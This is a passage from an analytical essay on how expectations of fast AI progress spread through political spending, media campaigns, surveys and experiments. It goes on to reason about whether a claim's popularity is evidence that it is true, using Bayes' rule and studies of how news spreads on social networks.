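But urgency can be justified even when it limits debate, as when a river is about to flood. Whether it is justified here depends on how fast AI is improving. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues thought commentators had overstated the pace, partly because models struggled with problems unlike those they had seen. Bareis similarly wrote that language models have trouble with logic because nobody designed them for it. Both arguments look much weaker now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

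In 2018, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen counted whom journalists quoted in 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products or announcements. These figures predate ChatGPT by four years, so they are only a rough guide to coverage today.

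### Paying people to pass it on

Since 2025, AI companies, their investors and their critics have all spent heavily to get their arguments to the public. The largest political spender is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political groups can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The network wants light national regulation that overrides state laws.

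Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, campaigns on issues instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported on the group's multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, using the nonprofit's sample scripts, one of which ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences. Viewers would not have learned who was paying. The details of the influencer offer come from *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article relaying Taylor Lorenz's investigation in *WIRED*.

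Some of the network's election ads don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that praised a Republican candidate, Chris Gober, for supporting technology investment to "defeat China". Voters can accept that message without a view on when AGI will arrive. Support for a race with China may therefore spread much further than the forecasts that originally justified it.

The main rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but it also has funding from the AI industry. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition may have less effect than it seems to, because a gift that covers other costs can free up other donors' money for elections.

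Safety organisations also pay creators. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for twenty videos at the price offered to the lifestyle influencers. Creators who accept its grants must disclose them, according to the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*. Leading the Future is less open about its payments. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke federal disclosure rules. Critics have also complained that Public First reveals too little about its donors.

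Sponsors mainly pay to reach an audience that already trusts the presenter. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, that got 1.8 million. Green told a reporter that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was silly. He passed the argument on without accepting it, and some of his viewers presumably did the same.

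The Frame Fellowship trains creators in an eight-week course. Its founders wanted to find, among other things, the "next AI-2027-shaped artifact", according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. They chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants, and 60% of each creator's output during the course had to concern AI's effects on society. If luck matters as much as the song-download experiment in the previous section suggests, supporting many creators is a sensible way to look for a hit.

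Others have made films. A trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views by April 2026. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released a video about extinction that it planned to show in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. The LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted in *rcc's Shortform* that the video would persuade newcomers, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous. Another user, who also had no data on viewers, thought this mattered less because many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI could kill everyone.

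### What the money did in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle, according to a count that Stan cites. The larger total in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state law on the safety of advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the issue. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It is plausible that a costly campaign against a little-known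 legislator made more people aware of his cause, though a losing candidate might be expected to say so.

The two networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Supporting likely winners gives a group a good win rate and perhaps the goodwill of some legislators, but it doesn't show whether the group can persuade voters.

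| Race | AI group's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
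| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

These results, from Stan and White, follow party more closely than AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. Some of them might have lost by more without the money. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates who did not.

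Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the issue helped shape several key races. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills or noise may think AI is overrated. The votes therefore reflect AI's popularity and provide very little evidence of how fast people expect it to improve.

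### A new name for AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would now call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The next day, ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that a State Department bureau had ordered its diplomats to use the new term. A week after the speech, Trump signed an order extending the change to all federal agencies.

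Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies the new name to whatever American law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A program that recommends films could therefore count, although researchers use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than any person. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

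Trump's stated objection was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had also asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Neither the objection nor the poll depended on a forecast about AI. The term "artificial intelligence" was also partly promotional. John McCarthy, who coined it in 1955, later recalled that he had needed a name to help raise money for a summer study.

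If the administration believed that machines would soon surpass people at nearly everything, one might expect it to plan for mass unemployment or a loss of control. At the launch, Vice President Vance, who had read "AI 2027", instead emphasised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An official could believe in short timelines and still oppose regulation, so this does not settle what Vance believes, and the new vocabulary is hardly evidence either way.

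The new name also makes it harder to track the spread of ideas by counting words. American government documents will now mention super intelligence far more often, even if nobody in the government has changed their mind. The name may also confuse the public. The LessWrong user who criticised the extinction video worried that viewers would think its warning about superintelligence referred to Trump's rebranding.

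Von der Leyen came closer to endorsing a forecast. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that "we expect this to happen already next year". Scientists and campaign groups accused her of hype. Unlike the 2023 statement she had quoted, her claim had a date, but "approach human reasoning" is too vague for a fair test. An imminent breakthrough is also a good argument for spending at a budget conference.

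Legislators can prepare for fast AI progress without predicting it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophes. A committee analysis said the bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Bareis finds this odd, but a legislator who saw a 10% chance of dangerous models arriving within five years could reasonably have voted for the bill, just as cities make builders prepare for earthquakes that may never come. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

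### Do warnings advertise AI?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and warns about their consequences. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted the company's claim that it is extremely persuasive, and helps to sell the app even if it does not work that well.

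*The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) applies a similar argument to warnings about superintelligence. Merchant, a technology journalist, says that company leaders have encouraged talk of extinction, and that the story leaves OpenAI and Anthropic in a position to make enormous profits. Such warnings make AI seem powerful, as Belsunces Gonçalves also argued, so investors may want a share in it and governments may ask its makers how to control it. Some companies evidently think that such talk won't scare off customers. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial in which Anthropic raised "hard questions" about the technology it sells.

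But many of the people giving the warnings want these companies to stop. ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups and safety organisations support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. Not all of these supporters fear extinction, but it is hard to see what most of them would gain from a higher valuation of OpenAI. Kokotajlo told the *Inquirer* that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI companies. He added that many of them might be too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

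Some of the movement's funders do have a stake. Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the AI race that Anthropic is part of. Merchant's claim could be true even if the warnings are sincere, because they can still make a company look more valuable.

The behaviour of the rest of the industry is better evidence of whether warnings about AI are simply good advertising. Leading the Future's donors paid millions to defeat a politician who wanted safety rules, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against the technology. The companies' allies would have little reason to fight the warnings if they were just good advertising. Technology shares also fell on the day in September 2026 when AI executives called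 for a slowdown, as an earlier section described. Warnings may still help particular companies. Opponents accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, and a customer who worries about AI might prefer a supplier that seems to worry too.

Bareis goes further than Merchant, arguing that any engagement with people who hype technology, even criticism, "is just feeding the attention machine". But if praise and criticism both count as promotion, no coverage could count against the theory, and Bareis's own article would be promoting chatbots. Bareis recommends ignoring such people or, if that fails, challenging their right to speak as authorities. That could reduce the attention they get, but it would leave their forecasts unexamined.

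## What the public comes to believe

A message can reach a large audience and change few minds. Suppose two million Americans finished Matt Shumer's viral essay and one in ten changed their view of AI because of it. That is 200,000 people, or less than 0.1% of American adults, which is too small a change to detect in an ordinary poll of a thousand people, with its margin of error of about three percentage points. Many readers of such an essay also already agree with it. To measure persuasion, researchers have to question the same people before and after they see a message, or compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

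### When people expect human-level AI

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes whether they expected certain changes and when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 answered. One question was whether AI development would result in computers or robots able to "perform all types of jobs as well as humans". People who said yes then chose one of six periods for when this would happen.

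| AI will lead to | Within ten years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| A very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| A very large improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
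| Superintelligent machines that people cannot control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues' figures show that most Swedes rejected the idea of human-level AI altogether. Those who expected it had fairly short timelines. Their median answer was 11 to 15 years, or the late 2030s, and fewer than one in five chose "more than 20 years". These figures don't support the paper's statement that people projected human-level AI beyond twenty years. The paper also puts the share expecting it within ten years at 12%, which seems to leave out the few who expected it in less than a year.

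The 72% who answered "never" may have been less certain than that answer suggests. They could choose only "will" or "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance of human-level AI would sensibly have chosen "will not". When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans for probabilities in 2018, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. It seems unlikely that Americans before ChatGPT really expected AI to advance so much faster than Swedes did after it. The 54% may partly reflect uncertainty, since people who have no idea often answer "about fifty-fifty" when someone asks for a probability.

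Wording affects experts' forecasts too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Fors Connolly and colleagues, respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating all occupations only by 2116. The Swedish question was closer to the one about occupations.

Some answers probably reflected a general mood about AI. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job, although a superintelligent machine ought to be able to do most jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. About two thirds of the group they call ambivalent (42% of the sample) expected each of three bad outcomes: mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. Among the optimists (47% of the sample), 21%, 14% and 11%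 expected these outcomes, respectively. The outcomes have quite different causes, so someone who judged each on its own evidence would have less reason to expect all of them or none.

### What Americans said in 2026

American surveys in 2026 mostly asked about AI's effects, which people can expect without expecting AGI. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a May survey by Elon University, 18% of adults said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, another 45% expected it to within five years, and only 16% said it never would. An AI that plans meals and answers emails would count as such an influence.

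In October, the polling firm CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults about AI and the economy. Berkowitz reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) that they expected AI to speed up growth but not create jobs. Their overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, slightly more negative than positive.

Trends in belief are harder to find because pollsters keep changing their questions. The share of adults who had used a chatbot or similar model in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026, according to Rainie and Anderson, but this measures use, not belief. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, much as in its 2022 survey, so three years of chatbots had apparently not turned the public decisively for or against AI.

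### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the public mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups largely agreed, however, about what AI could already do.

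*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, says that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half of them answered about 2027 and half about 2030. An internal poll surveyed 1,334 employees in all departments. For the questions about ability, respondents said when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that.

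Between 12% and 21% of public respondents answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them lowers the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, which may have pushed some doubtful employees into giving an answer.

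Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, and the 39% rose to 44%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a change that large in a sample this size. But this answer moved the most of several, so the change is more likely to be partly chance, and two surveys a month apart are weak evidence of a trend. AI executives had called for a slowdown three days before the second survey began, and President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" during it. Either event could have made AI seem more powerful to people who had learned nothing new about its abilities.

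Sacher and colleagues also fed people's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. These figures depend on the model, and hardly anyone would have given them if asked directly. Still, 5.4% is more than twice the usual rate, so even ordinary Americans' answers implied a dramatic change.

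### What could explain the gap

Selection, described in the section on forecasters and developers, would have to be extremely strong to produce the whole gap if the company recruited from the general public. Because 39% of the public believes in a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as doubters to join and stay to make up 91% of the staff. But the company recruits from people qualified to work there. If 70% of them already believed it, believers would have to be only about four times as likely to join and stay, which is much more plausible.

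Staff might also know something that outsiders do not. If they had seen secret models with remarkable abilities, they would probably have rated current AI much more highly than the public did, and they did not. But they may have been thinking only of released models, and private evidence can also be about the speed of progress. Someone who has watched several generations of a model fail at a task and then succeed may reasonably expect models to succeed at the next task too, while agreeing with everyone else about what today's model can do.

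Sacher and colleagues favour an explanation based on experience. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Beliefs about time saved also contributed most to the difference in implied growth. The gap in reported time savings could reflect the groups' different jobs, since AI is especially good at programming, but people who are enthusiastic about AI may also overestimate how much time it saves them.

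Incentives are a weaker explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its employees stood to gain if people believed in its products. But people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Employees who only wanted to promote the company would have had good reason to play down job losses.

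The survey can't separate experience from social influence, because people at an AI company both use AI all day and talk to colleagues who expect a great deal from it. Comparing departments would help, because if recruiters and lawyers who rarely use the newest models answered like engineers, hands-on experience would be a poor explanation. Knowing about AI doesn't always shorten people's timelines. In the Swedish survey, people who rated their own knowledge highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence.

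### Experiments with messages

Surveys like these can't show whether a particular message changed anyone's mind. To test this, researchers show the message to people chosen at random. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

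The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up by one point. Hoes and Gilardi admit that the question was muddled, because it asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" the harm. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

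The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many critics of AI companies believe. The second experiment suggested that it might. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for a reliable result. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

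This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't stop people worrying about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the wider complaint, because participants can rate both risks highly without choosing between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within days.

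Changing the date of a forecast seems to matter even less. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of American adults, about 2,400 people in all, that AI able to match people at most tasks would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to how soon they expected job losses or to their support for retraining and a universal basic income. Participants may not have believed the forecast, or may have thought they were unlikely to lose their jobs whenever the technology arrived.

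The public may judge warnings about AI partly by who gives them. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who don't understand the technology have to rely on cues from prominent experts. Less than two weeks after researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the alarm was loudest from AI's developers and that the world had to take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as united. They think that disagreements about AGI depend largely on views of history and technological change, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Their paper, a theoretical work from Georgetown University, does not test how the public responds to warnings from AI's developers.

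Some evidence suggests that such warnings persuade few people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tried to make respondents worry about catastrophic risks by telling them about warnings, and concluded that it had failed to make a plausible case. But respondents supported all six policies tested, including a "kill switch" and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulating AI is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful.

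People's views can change more on a topic they have hardly thought about. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. Most people have probably heard less about AI's environmental benefits than about robots taking over, so a single message can influence them more.

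### From belief to action

Many people who accept that AI is advancing quickly carry on as before, and local officials in the US are an example. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares officials' answers to the same questions in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became famous. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and officials became more pessimistic about its effects. Yet 57% did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the near future.

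An issue affects behaviour only if people think of it when they have a choice to make. Pollsters usually raise the subject themselves, so respondents don't have to think of it unprompted. In June 2026, 86% of the 1,007 likely voters polled for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Respondents could agree to that without giving anything up, whereas Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) included a question with a trade-off. In that poll, 54% of adults preferred more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Both organisations campaign for regulation, but the second result is more informative because respondents had to choose between oversight and speed.

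Voters who care about AI can choose between candidates on that basis only if the candidates differ on it. A study described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2025 found that Americans were less divided by party in their views of AI than of climate science. This makes it easier to agree on laws, but it also gives voters less reason to switch parties over AI. In the New York primary described in the previous section, both leading Democrats had campaigned on AI safety.

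People also weigh AI against other worries. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans estimated how likely each of fifteen global risks was. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* give an average of 45% for harmful consequences of AI, level with synthetic biology at the bottom of the list, compared with 69% for natural disasters and 68% for cyber attacks. AI would presumably rank higher today, though people's worries about AI now also cover several different things. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

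People seem more likely to act on AI risks that could affect their everyday lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different risks on 1,063 people. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, can't relate extinction to their own lives and underestimate exponential growth. For example, if AI can do one-hour tasks today and the length doubles every four months, it will manage 64-hour tasks in two years, but someone who expects it to gain an hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks.

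Distrust gives people a further reason to ignore a warning from an AI company. Leodex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies* reports that only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. People could distrust a company's decisions and still believe its forecasts, but those who suspect that a warning is an advertisement have little reason to act on it, even if the company is sincere.

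People who use AI can also judge it for themselves. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was associated with their experience with models such as ChatGPT. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and found that those in the quarter of jobs where AI already does the most work were three times as likely to mention a threat to their own work as those in the quarter where it does the least. The people in the most affected jobs may have noticed what AI could do, or read more about automation because their jobs seemed exposed.

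Personal experience can mislead in both directions. Someone whose free chatbot invents a train time may dismiss forecasts about far better systems, and someone who watches AI write a program in minutes may assume that it can run a hospital. People can also be impressed by AI without wanting to use it. In Anthropic's survey, 75% of Americans judged AI at least as good as people at research, but OraCore's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that nearly half wanted no AI in their own work even where they thought it was capable. Conversely, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that some people are happy to let AI help with daily chores but still worry about what it will do to society.

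Doing nothing is also a reasonable response for many people, because what they expect from AI doesn't settle what they should do now. A 60-year-old nurse who expects AI to match people at every job in fifteen years will have retired by then. A 25-year-old software engineer who expects the same has much more at stake, but may not know whether to learn a trade, save more or get better at using AI.

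## How to tell whether a belief spread because it was true

A young engineer deciding whether to retrain can't check most forecasts about AI. She may instead judge them by how many people believe them, or by who those people are and what they stand to gain. Either can mislead her, but both give her some evidence, and she can estimate how much.

### Origins and motives

The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a very unreliable way to learn about molecules, but the idea was correct. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from or because its supporters gain from it.

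Some criticism of rapid-development arguments comes close to this. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with a medieval archbishop who preached that the world was nearing its end. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares attending an AGI conference with attending a church service for someone else's faith. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. All three descriptions of believers could be accurate even if superintelligence were two years away. Despite its title, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport) makes a different sort of claim. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, which they could prove wrong by creating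 it.

A more careful critic makes a debunking argument, leaving open whether a claim is false and arguing that people would have come to believe it either way, so their belief is no evidence for it. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025), writing from inside the LessWrong community, suggests that many of its members may carry pain from before they could speak, express it by describing the world as horrifying, and feel briefly heard when others agree. Such a group would keep finding the outlook worse, whatever AI was doing. Valentine isn't sure that this happens, admits that it would be hard to disprove, and thinks the danger from AI is a real concern anyway. A commenter on LessWrong replied that even if the group's predictions are distorted, there is no particular reason to blame trauma.

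A successful debunking argument removes only the support a claim got from people believing it. For example, the quality of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete doesn't depend on the upbringing of the people who repost them.

### How much popularity adds

A claim's popularity is evidence for it only if the claim would have been less likely to become popular had it been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

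new odds = old odds × (chance of spreading if true ÷ chance of spreading if false),

where the odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The claim then goes viral. If it had a 0.6 chance of doing so if true and 0.5 if false, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of about 23%.

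| Chance of going viral if true | Chance of going viral if false | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |

People's motives for spreading a claim affect how strongly its popularity supports it. A reader who starts at 20% might assume that false claims rarely go viral, as in the top row, and move to 60%. She then learns that this claim is frightening, easy to repeat and profitable for several people with large audiences, so it would have had a 0.5 chance of going viral even if false. She should drop to 23%. Learning about the motives cancels most of the support she thought she had, but gives her no reason to go below 20%. For that she would need evidence against the claim itself, or a reason to think that false claims of this kind spread better than true ones.

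The ratio also depends on who spreads the belief. As with Shumer's essay, programmers' reports about their own work count for more than their predictions for lawyers, because many programmers would change their reports if the model kept failing. A reader who has already studied the evidence learns little from the fact that others believe the claim, unless they have seen something she hasn't.

### What happens to true and false news

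These chances are hard to measure directly because someone has to establish which claims are true. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known attempt in *The spread of true and false news online*. They took stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, found Twitter replies that linked to the fact-checks, and traced the original tweets and everyone who had retweeted them. This gave them about 126,000 cascades (a tweet plus its chain of retweets) from 2006 to 2017, involving about three million people.

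False stories on Twitter spread further and faster than true ones. They were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after allowing for how active, established and widely followed the original tweeter was. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts explained little of the difference. Novelty may partly explain it, because the false stories differed more from what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and people replied to them with more surprise.

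Fact-checkers might pick unusual stories, so Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had investigated. The results were nearly identical.

The study is good evidence that popularity on social media is a poor sign of truth, but much weaker evidence that a popular forecast is probably wrong. The students and fact-checkers judged claims that people could look up, with politics the largest category. It would be rash to apply the result to AI timelines, because nobody can look up whether AGI will arrive by 2030. If AI forecasts did behave the same way, a retweet would count slightly against them, and a ratio of 1/1.7 would lower a 20% belief to about 13%.

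A less famous result in the same paper may be more useful. The researchers counted a new cascade each time someone tweeted a story themselves instead of retweeting it. A larger share of true stories than of false ones had more than a thousand cascades. So a claim that many people raise separately may deserve more trust than one spread by a single long chain of retweets, although the people raising it could all have read the same newspaper.

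The false stories also seemed to pass through long chains of people, while true stories relied more on a few big broadcasts. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared only cascades of the same size, and the difference disappeared. Large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about, and more of the false stories became large. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives the example of a true story and a false one that have each reached 100 people. They will have spread in much the same way, but a false story is more likely to get that far. The stories differ in how readily each person passes them on, which is roughly the contagion rate c in the epidemic model.

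An observer therefore can't tell whether a claim is true from the shape of its spread. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports longer chains for fake news on the Chinese network Weibo too, but its examples include a true story and a fake one that each reached about 600 people by broadcast alone. False stories also don't always end up bigger. In Chilean data described in *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), false content grew in two hours to a size that true content took six hours to reach, but true content about COVID-19 eventually overtook it.

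### Why friends come to agree

People who know each other can come to share a belief without having persuaded each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after Joey, Joey might have inspired him. But they might have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Or they might both be jumping because the bridge is collapsing.

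Economists call this the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their image in a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about optics could see the two move together without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. An earlier paper, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1991), separates the effect of a group's behaviour from the effect of its other characteristics. As an example of the second effect, an employee may come to expect AGI soon because of what engineers with early access to new models show her, even if none of them gives a date.

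More data doesn't solve the problem of telling whether one friend influenced another. Suppose some hidden trait, such as a taste for bold ideas, makes people more likely both to become friends and to accept short AI timelines. If Joey accepted short timelines last month, Joey is more likely to have the trait. Ian, as Joey's friend, is then more likely to have it too, and so to accept short timelines next month. Joey's belief will predict Ian's even if they never discuss AI.

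Shalizi and Thomas showed how easily researchers can mistake the effect of a hidden trait for influence. An influential 2007 study had argued that obesity spreads between friends, partly because people seemed to resemble the friends they named more than those friends resembled them. This asymmetry looked like influence, since people presumably look up to the friends they name. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait drove everybody's behaviour and nobody influenced anyone. If the asymmetry were a reliable sign of influence, it should have appeared in only half of these networks, but it appeared in about 77%.

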